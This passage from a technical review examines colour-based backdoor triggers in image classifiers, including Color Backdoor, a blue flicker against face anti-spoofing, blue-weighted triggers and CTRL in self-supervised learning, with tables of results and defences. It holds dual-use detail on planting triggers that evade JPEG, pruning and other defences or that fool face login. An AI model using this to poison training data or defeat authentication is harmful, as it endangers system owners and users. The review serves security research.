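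They also cite research showing that people classify objects by shape more than by colour. That explains why a person would still call a pinkish dog a dog, but it doesn't show that the person would fail to notice the tint.

The claim is more plausible for a single picture sent to a working system than for a training set. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 gives 2,500 images the same colour cast and puts them all in one class, where they make up about a third of the images. Someone scrolling through that class could compare the shifted images with the unshifted ones, and would also see that most of the shifted ones are mislabelled.

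Tighter limits weaken the attack. Jiang and colleagues varied all three limits together for LUV shifts on ImageNet.

| Minimum PSNR | Largest error allowed | Minimum SSIM | Maximum LPIPS | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 40 levels | 0.88 | 0.024 | 99.13% |
| 18 dB | 32 levels | 0.89 | 0.022 | 98.55% |
| 20 dB | 25.5 levels | 0.90 | 0.020 | 98.16% |
| 22 dB | 20 levels | 0.91 | 0.018 | 95.43% |
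| 24 dB | 16 levels | 0.92 | 0.016 | 90.66% |

FTrojan succeeded on 99.38% of its ImageNet pictures with an error of only about 3.3 levels. The comparison is loose, because FTrojan's test used 16 classes instead of 1,000 and Color Backdoor's actual errors may have been well below the maximum. It still fits the earlier argument that broad tints are harder for networks to learn than fine patterns, because photographs already vary in overall colour.

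That natural variation could also explain a small drop in clean accuracy, because some clean photographs may have a colour cast close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.1% with the LUV trigger, although the starting figure is 70.9% in the journal version. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% made the drop larger, and accuracy on GTSRB fell from 93.4% to 87.6%. Lowering the rate to 3% still gave attack success rates of 93–96% across the four datasets.

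### Compression and other common defences

Jiang and colleagues tested three defences that alter images before the network classifies them. DeepSweep briefly retrains the network on transformed images and also transforms the test images. ShrinkPad shrinks each image by two pixels and pads it with black. The third defence is JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and includes Filter, an earlier attack that uses an Instagram-style photo filter as its trigger.

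| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color Backdoor | 97.55% | 87.64% | 93.61% | 96.89% |
| Filter | 99.14% | 85.56% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
| ReFool | 92.47% | 86.37% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| BadNets | 99.98% | 54.64% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blended | 96.03% | 53.20% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 45.66% | 57.13% | 13.05% |

JPEG compression lowered the network's clean accuracy from 89.8% to 81.8% but hardly affected the Color Backdoor attack. The attack also succeeded on 95.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 99.1% of GTSRB images after compression. JPEG mostly discards fine detail and preserves the average colour of each block, so it leaves a uniform colour shift largely intact. Since JPEG normally stores images in YCbCr, the trigger also survives re-encoding in another colour space.

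Filter and ReFool did about as well as Color Backdoor against the other two defences, so JPEG accounts for most of Color Backdoor's lead. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lead to a search guided by robustness, but that search scores only how quickly a surrogate model learns the trigger, and it never compresses or resizes the images. The uniformity of the shift is a simpler explanation, though it doesn't explain why JPEG was so damaging to Filter, whose trigger also changes colour across the picture.

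Color Backdoor also evaded the five defences from the first section. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored network an anomaly score below 2, close to that of a clean network, as expected for a tint that covers every pixel. STRIP failed as it did with FTrojan, because blending weakens the trigger. Fine-pruning failed because the attack's success rate stayed above clean accuracy however many neurons it removed.

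Spectral signatures could not separate 500 triggered images from 5,000 clean ones. This test was fairer than the one in the CCIBA paper because the triggered images were a small minority. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a global colour change affects most of the network's neurons, so triggered images don't stand out along one direction.

Grad-CAM's heat maps looked much the same for a clean picture and its triggered copy, with both centred on the object. LIME, another explanation tool, highlighted the object in a clean picture but the whole image in a triggered one. The team used this example to explain how the attack works. A defender might be able to use the same difference to detect the attack, though one example is too little to judge by.

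### Defences aimed at the colour shift

One possible defence is to shift the colours of each incoming image by a random amount to try to cancel the trigger. Jiang and colleagues tried this 50 times, shifting each coordinate by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. The attack's success fell sharply in some runs and stayed high in others. The defence worked only when the random shift opposed the trigger, and a shift in the same direction as the trigger could strengthen the attack.

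Jiang and colleagues later reported results for three sizes of random shift. On CIFAR-10, the smallest shift cut the attack's success rate to 83.1% and clean accuracy to 81.8%. A shift twice as large cut them to 64.2% and 72.6%. For CIFAR-100, two columns in the table appear to be swapped, because as printed the defence would raise clean accuracy from 65.9% to 75.1%. With the columns switched back, the results are similar to those on CIFAR-10.

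A defender can also vary colours during training, so that the network learns to rely on them less. Jiang and colleagues randomly changed hue and saturation by up to 30%. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate still ranged from 81.62% for HSV shifts to 96.80% for XYZ shifts. The rate fell most for HSV shifts, by 12.6 points, which makes sense because the augmentation changed two of HSV's three coordinates. It didn't change the third, value, so any brightness change in the trigger would have remained a reliable clue.

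For YCbCr shifts on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate rose from 83.0% to 85.9% with augmentation. There is no obvious reason why augmentation would help the attack, so the rise probably reflects variation between training runs. This is another reason not to rank the colour spaces by differences of a few points.

Reducing the number of colour levels lowered the network's clean accuracy much more than the attack's success rate. With four levels for each of red, green and blue, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 38.6%, while the attack succeeded on 95.3% of images. Some of those successes may have had little to do with the trigger, because a network that misclassifies most clean images could be assigning many of them to the attacker's class.

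The most effective defence converts each incoming image to greyscale and then uses a second network, DDColor, to predict its colours. The defender also varies the colours in the classifier's training images to help it handle errors in those predictions. Jiang and colleagues trained the recolouring network on three sets of images.

| Training data for recolouring | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
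|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.55% | 89.77% | 96.27% | 65.86% |
| The poisoned dataset | 7.32% | 85.35% | 6.77% | 62.04% |
| A clean copy of the dataset | 4.22% | 87.52% | 3.01% | 65.89% |
| Other images, such as ImageNet | 5.77% | 76.05% | 4.96% | 50.22% |

The first of the three versions is the most realistic, because a victim who had a clean copy of the dataset wouldn't need the poisoned one. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 7%, even though the recolouring network had learned from poisoned images, but it also lowered accuracy by roughly four points. Using unrelated images lowered accuracy by 14–16 points.

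The LUV triggers in this test must have worked mainly through colour, because greyscale conversion removes colour but keeps brightness, and a trigger that relied on brightness should have survived at least in part. An attacker who expected this defence could choose a pure brightness shift, which worked as a trigger on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a shift against greyscale conversion.

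Subtracting each image's own average colour would be simpler. If *p* is a pixel and the bar marks an average over the image, then

(p + t) − (p̄ + t) = p − p̄

Subtracting each image's average colour completely removes a shift that is constant in RGB or YCbCr, except where clipping has altered some pixels. It would also work against brightness shifts, but would be less exact for shifts in HSV, Lab or LUV. It would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because average colour helps to identify objects such as ships and aeroplanes. Neither Color Backdoor paper includes this defence.

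### Flashlights and coloured lenses

Unlike most faint triggers, a broad colour cast of 10 or 20 levels can still work when captured by a camera. The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* describes a test in which an iPhone 13's flashlight served as the trigger for an ImageNet classifier. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, but the appendix doesn't report how many photographs were used or how far away the light was. A flashlight brightens nearby surfaces more than distant ones, so this trigger was only roughly uniform.

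In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues tested the attack with a stop sign, three coloured lenses and a network trained to recognise road signs, and it succeeded 96.3%, 98.7% and 98.1% of the time. They imagine an attacker secretly fitting such a lens to a self-driving car's camera. A lens removes a fixed share of the light at each wavelength, so it changes bright areas more than dark ones, whereas the digital attack shifts every pixel by the same amount.

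A trigger that works through ordinary light could also be activated by accident. Sunset, coloured street lighting or a camera's faulty white balance might produce a similar colour cast, and the resulting errors could alert the victim. Jiang and colleagues report clean accuracy on standard test sets, but no tests under unusual lighting.

### Defences since 2023

Later defences cover many kinds of trigger but often leave out uniform colour shifts. *UNICORN* (2023) comes closest to covering them. Earlier methods for reconstructing triggers assume that the attacker pastes or blends a pattern into the pixels. UNICORN also allows the pattern to lie in a transformed version of the image, so it can represent triggers such as Instagram filters and WaNet's warping. It should also be able to represent a colour shift, since software can convert an image to another colour space and back.

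Two defences from autumn 2026 seem less suited to the problem. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, divide an image into regions, repaint them one at a time, and check whether the classifier changes its answer. They skip large regions, which are likely to be the main object or the background. If the whole image has a colour shift, repainting one small region leaves the shift everywhere else. For small images, the method fills the gap using neighbouring pixels, which have the same shift.

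*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs each image, then restores it with an image-generating model guided by the blurred image and a description of the original's content. Blurring would leave a uniform colour shift almost unchanged, so the model might reproduce the shift, or it might restore more typical colours. The paper's classifier tests don't show which would happen, because their five attacks include patches, blended pictures and WaNet but no uniform colour shift.

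### Matching the colour to the target class

A trigger's colour can matter even when the trigger is plainly visible. Herath and colleagues ran the hair-colour tests described earlier in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and send the model changes to a central server. Two of the ten participants were attackers, and 30% of each attacker's images carried the trigger. An image-editing model added the black or white masks and sunglasses, leaving the person, pose and background nearly unchanged.

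The most effective colour for masks and sunglasses was always the one closer to the hair colour in the target class. White masks did better than black ones by seven points when the attackers wanted black hair labelled as blond, and black masks did better in the opposite direction. With sunglasses, white pairs reached 94.1% and black pairs 87.9% when the target was blond hair. When the target was black hair, black pairs reached 96.6% and white pairs 93.0%.

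The likely reason is that a hair-colour classifier already associates light areas around the head with blond hair and dark areas with black hair, so a white mask reinforces an existing association. Herath and colleagues measured success rates but did not examine the model's internal features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The difference for a single accessory could easily be chance. In the attack that targeted blond hair, the 84.70% average for black masks has a standard deviation of 11.1 points, which is larger than the seven-point gain. The consistency across tests is more convincing. Herath and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a stronger attack and a server that filtered out unusual updates, and the matching colour did better all eight times. If colour made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but the tests shared images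 and were not fully independent.

Trigger colour made little difference in *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors in systems that locate objects in pictures. Its main trigger was a blue square, and green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares gave very similar success rates on traffic signs. The two results are compatible because a solid square is easy to learn in any colour, and the colours in that test had no particular link to the attacker's goal.

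Color Backdoor may have worked better because its colour shift suited the target class. Jiang and colleagues always used the first class in each dataset as the target. In CIFAR-10 that class is aeroplanes, which people often photograph against the sky, so a shift towards pale blue would make any picture slightly more like an aeroplane picture. Repeating the search with frogs or deer as the target would show how much this helped.

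## Triggers in the red, green or blue channel alone

An attacker can also leave the image in RGB and change a single channel. Blue is an attractive choice because its weight in luminance is only 0.114, compared with 0.299 for red and 0.587 for green, but a network receives all three channels on the same scale. Adding 9 to blue raises luminance by about 1.0 and adding 9 to green raises it by 5.3, although both changes have the same PSNR.

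Changing only the blue channel mostly changes chroma, but it also changes luminance slightly because it lacks the small cut in green that keeps luminance fixed when an attacker raises Cb.

A change to the blue channel can be easy to see over a broad area, despite blue's low luminance weight. On mid-grey, lowering one channel from 128 to 110 gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 8.8 for blue, 8.3 for red and 13.4 for green, all far above the usual threshold of 1. By this formula, a broad tint is less visible in blue than in green, but no less visible than in red. Blue's advantage is in fine patterns, because sensitivity to yellow-violet contrast falls steeply as stripes get narrower.

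### A blue flicker in face videos

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, spread a blue trigger over time instead of across the picture. They attacked a face login system that uses two networks. The first decides whether the camera sees a live person or a "rebroadcast", such as a photograph or video of an authorised user shown by an impostor. The second identifies the person, but only if the video passes as live. The attacker wants rebroadcasts that carry the trigger to pass as live.

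The trigger multiplies the blue channel of frame *j* by

(1 − Δ) + Δ cos(2π(j − 1) / T)

The period *T* is the number of frames in one cycle, and the amplitude Δ sets the trigger's strength. The factor varies between 1 and 1 − 2Δ, so the trigger can only reduce blue. Guo and colleagues used a period of two frames in their attacks, the fastest flicker possible in a video. Every second frame keeps its original blue values, and the others lose a fraction 2Δ of theirs. With Δ = 0.07, the blue value of a mid-grey pixel alternates between 128 and 110.

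The team reports that the flicker is hard to notice when Δ is below 0.1 and imperceptible at 0.07, and that it is less visible with a period of two frames than with a period of eight. These limits come from the team's own viewing, not from a test with other people.

Fast colour flicker should be hard to see. Vision scientists have long matched the brightness of two colours by alternating them 10–20 times a second, because at that speed the colours blend and only a difference in brightness still flickers. At 25 frames a second, a two-frame period gives 12.5 cycles a second, which is within that range. However, changing blue alone also changes the brightness slightly. On mid-grey with Δ = 0.07, luminance drops by about 2% in every second frame, which a careful viewer might detect on a large, bright screen. Raising green by about two levels in the same frames would roughly cancel the drop.

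### Weak in training, strong at the login

Guo and colleagues assume that the victim buys training videos from an outside supplier, checks them and discards any with wrong labels. The attacker therefore adds the trigger only to videos of live people and leaves their labels unchanged. As is usual in clean-label attacks, the difficulty is that the network can learn to classify these videos with little reliance on the trigger.

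In the team's solution, the attacker trains a substitute detector and poisons the live videos that the detector scores as least likely to be live. In a further version, the attacker also makes small adversarial changes to those videos, which hide the usual signs of a live person from the detector.

Training always used Δ = 0.07. The attacker can use a stronger signal during the attack, because it no longer has to get past someone inspecting a dataset, and face logins often run unattended. The table shows success rates on 1,600 rebroadcast videos when the attacker poisoned 123 live training videos, which is 30% of the live training videos and about 7.6% of the whole training set.

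| Δ at test time | Blue left in every second frame | Random videos | Hard videos | Hard videos with adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 86% | 2.2% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 80.4% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4.5% | 78.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 4.9% | 79.2% | 99.4% |

With the faint signal at both stages, the attack succeeded on 52–63% of rebroadcasts. It came close to 100% only when the signal removed at least 40% of the blue from every second frame, well above the team's visibility limit. The attack also succeeded more often when more of the live videos were poisoned. With half of them poisoned, the faint signal alone succeeded 92.8% of the time for hard videos without adversarial changes, while no version exceeded 6% with a tenth poisoned.

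Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 97.6% for hard videos and 96.7% for those with adversarial changes, in the 30% setting.

The results provide little evidence about whether blue is easy to learn. An earlier attack, published in 2019 with two of the same authors, varied the brightness of whole frames. In a clean-label setting, it required poisoning more than half of the live videos and using a very visible signal. When the attacker poisoned 30% of the live videos at random, the blue trigger succeeded no more often than the model made ordinary errors, so the improvement over the brightness attack came mostly from choosing hard videos to poison. Guo and colleagues did not test the brightness trigger on videos chosen in the same way.

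The attack's success depended heavily on the design of the victim's network. The main detector condenses each frame into 1,000 numbers and passes these to a component that processes the frames in order. A second detector, InceptionI3D, uses filters that span several frames at once. With hard videos, the faint signal succeeded on 92.1% of rebroadcasts against InceptionI3D, compared with 52.4% against the main detector. Even random poisoning reached 91.6% against InceptionI3D at Δ = 0.3. The difference is probably because a filter that covers neighbouring frames can subtract the blue in one from the blue in the next. InceptionI3D also lost more clean accuracy than the main detector. With 40% of the live videos poisoned, its clean accuracy fell from 99% to 93.2% for hard videos, so the paper is slightly wrong to say that the loss stays below 5%.

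The attack was less effective on a smaller collection of face videos with 165 live examples. Hard videos at a 30% rate gave success rates from 40.5% at Δ = 0.07 to 87.5% at Δ = 0.3.

The trigger must also leave the face recognisable, because an impostor who is accepted as live must still be identified as the right person. The second network identified all 50 people correctly at every trigger strength. This test was easy because its frames came from the same 100 videos as the network's training frames.

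The camera would be a harder problem for a real impostor. Guo and colleagues added the flicker to video files after recording, whereas an impostor would play a video on a screen in front of the system. Unless the camera's exposures lined up with the screen's frames, each exposure would mix light from neighbouring frames and weaken a two-frame flicker. A slower cycle would be weakened less, but Guo and colleagues say it would be easier to see. They leave physical attacks to future work and suggest changing the lighting to carry the signal.

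### Moving a trigger's strength towards blue

Wu and colleagues, whose clean-label attacks appeared earlier, apply the same idea to still images. They argue that blue-sensitive S cones make up only about 5% of the eye's cones, and that blue is weighted 0.0722 in the luminance formula for light intensities. They conclude that an attacker should weaken a trigger in green and strengthen it in blue.

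One of Wu and colleagues' tests uses the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty into each image. The standard version gives that picture a weight of 0.2 in every channel. They changed the weights to 0.2 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.3 for blue. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, with images chosen either at random or because they were hard for a network to classify.

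| Poisoning rate | Images | Equal weights | More blue, less green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random | 53.4% | 60.5% |
| 1% | Hard | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.5% | Random | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| 2.5% | Hard | 85.2% | 94.3% |

Attack success rose in every row, by 7 to 23 points, while clean accuracy stayed around 94%. The smaller gains are uncertain because different runs or settings can shift the result by 14 points. What looks like the same equal-weight attack at a 2.5% rate succeeds 52.0% of the time here but 66.4% elsewhere in the paper.

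Changing the red, green and blue weights from 0.2 each to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 keeps their sum at 0.6 but makes the trigger stronger. If Hello Kitty differs from the original image by the same amount in every channel, the squared change is proportional to 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 with equal weights and 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14 with the new ones, a rise of 17%. The change in luminance falls by about a quarter. This helps the attacker, because the network receives a somewhat larger signal while the eye receives less brightness contrast. But because the triggers differ in strength, the experiment doesn't show that blue is a better carrier at equal strength.

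### Whether networks learn blue as easily

Another of the team's tests does compare the channels at equal strength, using a variant of BppAttack that reduces the number of levels in one channel and leaves the other two unchanged. All the attacks use clean labels and a 2.5% poisoning rate.

| Levels left in the altered channel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 84.1% | 72.2% | 68.6% |
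| About 12 | 67.6% | 73.8% | 60.0% |

Blue ranked last both times, while red and green swapped places. Wu and colleagues suggest that features in red and green are more valuable to networks. The order could also depend on the target class, aeroplanes. *BadDet+* offers weak evidence for blue's low ranking, since its blue square often had the lowest success rate of the five coloured squares, but the differences were small. A solid blue square also usually changes red and green, so it doesn't test the blue channel alone.

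Blue can still be the best choice for an attacker, because it can be changed more than red or green for the same effect on brightness. Before dithering, cutting blue to about 8 levels gives roughly five times the squared error of the usual BppAttack trigger, which leaves 32 levels in every channel. But the typical luminance error is smaller, about 1.1 compared with 1.5 on a 0–255 scale. Dithering then turns the error into fine grain, which people see least well in blue. The Hello Kitty trigger has broad shapes instead of fine grain, so extra blue there could appear as a tint.

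Wu and colleagues also altered a visible 3 × 3 pixel patch. This experiment is the most direct evidence that a network can learn from the blue channel alone.

| Red and green in the patch | Blue in the patch | 1% poisoned, random | 1% poisoned, hard | 2.5% poisoned, random | 2.5% poisoned, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white pattern | Black-and-white pattern | 42.0% | 90.7% | 78.3% | 93.0% |
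| Unchanged | Black-and-white pattern | 40.9% | 74.7% | 68.1% | 91.2% |
| All black | All black | 12.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 74.6% |
| Unchanged | All black | 12.2% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 70.8% |

"Black" and "white" here mean the lowest and highest values in a channel. Restricting the pattern to blue lowered results by 1 to 16 points. In every column, an alternating pattern in blue alone beat a solid black patch in all three channels. The arrangement of the pixels mattered more than the number of channels. These patches are still easy to see. On a mid-grey background, the blue-only pattern alternates between olive and bright blue.

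The team's evidence on visibility is the argument about cones, example images and a computed score that compares the edges in two pictures. They used the score to choose images in which each blended trigger is least visible, such as those with busy backgrounds. At a 1% poisoning rate, adding this selection step to the blue-weighted Blended attack on hard images lowered its success from 84.1% to 77.5%. The team did not test the triggers on human viewers, so its evidence cannot establish how much moving strength into blue changed their visibility.

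The stronger blue signal didn't help the attack against every defence. Anti-backdoor learning looks for training examples that a network learns unusually fast, then makes the network unlearn them. At a 3% poisoning rate, it cut the success rate of the blue-weighted Blended attack on hard images from 97.1% to 1.8%.

### A different target for each channel

An attacker can give red, green and blue each their own backdoor if the network responds to the three channels separately. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that hides a trigger in the DCT coefficients of one RGB channel, with each channel assigned its own target class. For example, a trigger in the red channel might make the network classify any picture as a bird, while one in the green channel makes it choose ship.

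The three triggers succeeded on 93–95% of CIFAR-10 images. The network therefore learned three faint signals at once and rarely confused them, since an image assigned to another trigger's target class would count as a failure. This is possible because a first-layer filter can weight one channel heavily and the others near zero.

A second version of the attack uses triggers in all three channels together to make the model predict one class. It succeeded about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10.

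A high success rate with all three triggers doesn't show that the network needs all three. It may add up the evidence from the three channels and choose the attacker's class once the total passes a threshold. One channel would then supply about a third of the full signal, which might sometimes be enough. To make the network respond only when all three are present, an attacker would probably have to include training images that carry only one or two of the triggers and keep their correct labels.

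The separation should survive if a victim converts the images to YCbCr. Adding 1 to a single channel gives these changes:

| Channel raised by 1 | Y | Cb | Cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.299 | −0.169 | +0.500 |
| Green | +0.587 | −0.331 | −0.419 |
| Blue | +0.114 | +0.500 | −0.081 |

Each trigger now appears in all three coordinates, but in different proportions, so a network can still tell them apart. Losing chroma detail is more serious, because if compression removes a fine pattern from Cb and Cr, only its Y component remains. All three triggers then become grey patterns that differ only in strength. A green trigger would look like a red one at twice the strength, and a blue trigger would nearly vanish.

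The paper uses example pictures to support its claim that the triggers are imperceptible. Its design also loses some of the advantage of hiding a trigger in the blue channel, because a trigger in green changes luminance about five times as much as an equal one in blue.

Backdoors with different trigger colours seem harder to keep separate when every training label is correct. In *Clean-label multi-backdoor attack method based on feature regulation and color separation*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw triggers along the edges in an image, with a different RGB colour for each target class. With two backdoors on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the success rates were 97.6% and 91.6%, an average of 94.6%, compared with 58.0% for the best of three earlier clean-label attacks.

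The trigger-drawing network had to be trained with a substitute classifier for two backdoors to work reliably. Without the substitute, a single backdoor still succeeded 97.1% of the time, but two backdoors succeeded only 74.6% and 24.4% of the time. The victim's network could easily learn that coloured edges mattered, but it had much more trouble learning which colour corresponded to which class.

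## Chroma triggers when training scrambles colour

Most of the attacks so far targeted networks trained on labelled images with unaltered colours. Many image models now start with self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled images and usually changes their colours at random. These random changes make a colour trigger hard to plant, because they train the network to ignore the kind of change the trigger relies on.

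### Learning from altered copies

In self-supervised learning, a network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. Training makes two randomly altered copies of a picture and adjusts the encoder to give both copies similar features. SimCLR, a widely used method, also makes the features of different pictures less similar, while BYOL and SimSiam do not. A developer can then train a small classifier on the features with relatively few labelled images.

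The random alterations, called augmentations, determine what the encoder learns to ignore. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, used a typical set. They cropped each copy at random and enlarged it to full size, and they flipped half of the copies. Each copy had an 80% chance of colour jitter, which multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and rotates hue by up to 36 degrees. Each copy also had a 20% chance of being converted to grey.

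Colour jitter applies the same transformation to every pixel of a copy. It can make a fine chroma wave stronger, weaker or differently tinted, but the wave still rises and falls in the same places. A trigger that shifts colour uniformly is more vulnerable because jitter produces similar shifts.

Converting a picture to grey keeps only its luminance, so it removes any trigger confined to chroma, although hue jitter before the conversion can leave a trace because rotating hue slightly changes luminance. Both copies of a picture stay in colour in 64% of pairs. In another 32%, only one copy is grey, and training pushes the encoder to give the copy with the trigger the same features as the copy without it.

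### CTRL: fine waves without labels

CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues (not the team that tested lossy compression), adds FTrojan's two fine waves to the Cb and Cr channels. The attacker can add images to the training set but doesn't know the encoder's design or the training method. In the main experiments, 1% of the training images carried the trigger, which on CIFAR-10 is 500 images, or a tenth of the target class.

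The attacker needs no labels because the trigger goes only into pictures of the target class, such as trucks. Training pulls together the features of two copies of a triggered truck picture, both of which show parts of the truck and the waves, so the encoder learns to place the waves near trucks in feature space. When the victim later trains a classifier on clean labelled images, it learns to label that region "truck". The encoder also places a triggered picture of a cat in that region, so the classifier labels the cat "truck".

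Li and colleagues describe this with a simplified model, in which the features of a triggered picture are a weighted average of the picture's features and the trigger's:

f(x*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Here *x* is a truck, *r* is the trigger, *x*\* is the triggered truck and α is the trigger's weight. Marking the second copy with ⁺, the similarity between the two copies is

f(x\*)·f(x\*⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

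The first term compares the truck with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term compares the truck with the trigger, so increasing the total similarity should draw their features together.

The model nearly assumes its own conclusion. It treats all feature vectors as having length 1, but a weighted average of two such vectors has length 1 only if they are identical. It also assumes that augmentation leaves the trigger's features unchanged, which is false for grey copies.

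The team's measurements are better evidence. For triggered test pictures, they found the 100 nearest clean pictures in the encoder's feature space and counted how many came from the target class. As the trigger grew stronger, that share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0, and the attack's success rose and fell with it.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain the fall in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. If the waves dominate the poisoned pictures, the encoder can match the two copies by the waves alone, without linking the waves to trucks. In training with labels, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% however strong the trigger became, because the label links the trigger to the target class.

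### Surviving augmentation

Li and colleagues say that the waves resist augmentation because they repeat across the whole picture. A random crop can miss a small sticker but always contains many cycles of a wave. Enlarging the crop back to full size stretches the waves, by up to about 2.2 times when the crop covers a fifth of the picture's area, so the encoder has to respond to a range of wavelengths.

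Their comparison with an earlier attack supports this argument. A small patch placed at random positions succeeded on 33–53% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the training method, while CTRL succeeded on 62–85%. When the patch was fixed in one corner, it succeeded on only about 11%, roughly the rate for a clean encoder.

The argument doesn't cover greyscale, which removes the waves completely. CTRL probably still works because most pairs of copies remain in colour. The team didn't test greyscale or colour jitter separately, so it is unknown how much either weakens the attack.

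In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding blur. They trained SimSiam encoders on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With cropping, flipping, colour jitter and greyscale, CTRL succeeded on 35.6% of images. When they added random Gaussian blur, its success rate fell to 1.04%, the level of a clean encoder. Clean accuracy fell from 73.7% to 71.0%.

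Blur therefore stopped a colour trigger that had survived the colour augmentations. This agrees with the smoothing tests on FTrojan. SimCLR's original ImageNet recipe already includes blur, so some victims would be protected against CTRL by default.

### A stronger signal at test time

As with Guo and colleagues' blue flicker, the attacker can strengthen the waves after training, when nobody is inspecting a dataset. Keeping the waves weaker during training also avoids a problem specific to self-supervised training, where waves that are too strong stop the encoder from learning the link.

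By default, CTRL raises the wave coefficients by 50 in the training images and by 100 at test time. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, raising the test-time strength from 50 to 250 increased success from 36% to 99%. The paper's headline claim of at least 99% success thus depends on a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned images. By the calculation in the FTrojan section, PSNR is about 38 dB at a strength of 50, 32 dB at 100 and 24 dB at 250.

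The 36% figure is uncertain because another test in the same paper gives 67.3% at a strength of 50. The two tests may have used different classifiers or different strengths in training.

### Three sets of results

Li's team measured this kind of trigger in both of its papers, and Sun and colleagues reran CTRL with the published code. All three sets of experiments poisoned 1% of the training images. The table shows attack success rates.

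| Dataset | Training method | CTRL paper | Li's 2023 paper | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 85.3% | 98.3% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 61.9% | 61.5% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 74.9% | – | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 68.8% | 98.1% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 42.3% | 82.5% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 83.9% | – | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 20.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
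| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 37.9% | 45.1% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 39.2% | – | 35.6% |

The attack clearly works, since its success rate on a clean encoder would be about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. It also barely changes clean accuracy, but its success rate varies far more than FTrojan's did in supervised training, where every default attack exceeded 99%.

Sun and colleagues attribute their low CIFAR-10 results to a better training setup. Their encoders classified about 90% of clean images correctly, compared with about 80% in the CTRL paper. Better training can't be the whole explanation, because their ImageNet-100 encoders were also much more accurate than Li's (71–77% against 40–46%), yet CTRL did better in two of the three comparisons.

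The attack's success also depends on the encoder's design. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the success rate ranged from 85.3% with ResNet18 to 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, a smaller network. Li and colleagues call the attack insensitive to the encoder model, which is hard to reconcile with that difference.

CTRL can reduce accuracy on triggered images even when the victim uses the encoder for a different task. Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder during training on CIFAR-100, then used its features to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images but only 20.5% of triggered ones. The attacker couldn't directly choose which wrong class it predicted, because the two datasets have different classes.

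### Why an augmentation makes a poor trigger

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, presented at the CVPR 2025 conference, prove a limit on colour triggers in this setting. They call an encoder *F* perfectly trained if it gives identical features to all augmented copies of any picture:

F(A₁(x)) = F(A₂(x)) for every picture x and all augmentations A₁ and A₂

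Their theorem states that nobody can backdoor such an encoder with a trigger that is one of the augmentations. If the trigger *T* is an augmentation, the equation applies to it, so F(T(x)) = F(A(x)) for any other augmentation *A*. A triggered cat image then has exactly the same features as any other augmented version of that image, so no classifier that uses those features can tell them apart.

The same reasoning rules out more triggers than Zhang and colleagues mention. Let *C* be a crop, *G* the same crop followed by conversion to grey, and *r* a trigger that leaves luminance unchanged. Then

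F(C(x + r)) = F(G(x + r)) = F(G(x)) = F(C(x))

The first and last steps hold because the encoder is perfectly trained, and the middle step holds because the two pictures have identical grey versions. A pure chroma trigger would therefore not change a perfectly trained encoder's output. This includes CTRL's waves, even though they are not an augmentation.

CTRL's success shows that real encoders fall short of this ideal. Training reduces the difference between coloured and grey copies but doesn't eliminate it, because the encoder is trained on a limited number of random pairs and each colour picture contains useful information that the grey version lacks.

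The theorem also applies only while the encoder stays perfectly trained. An attacker who can retrain the encoder may break that condition for triggered images and preserve it for all others.

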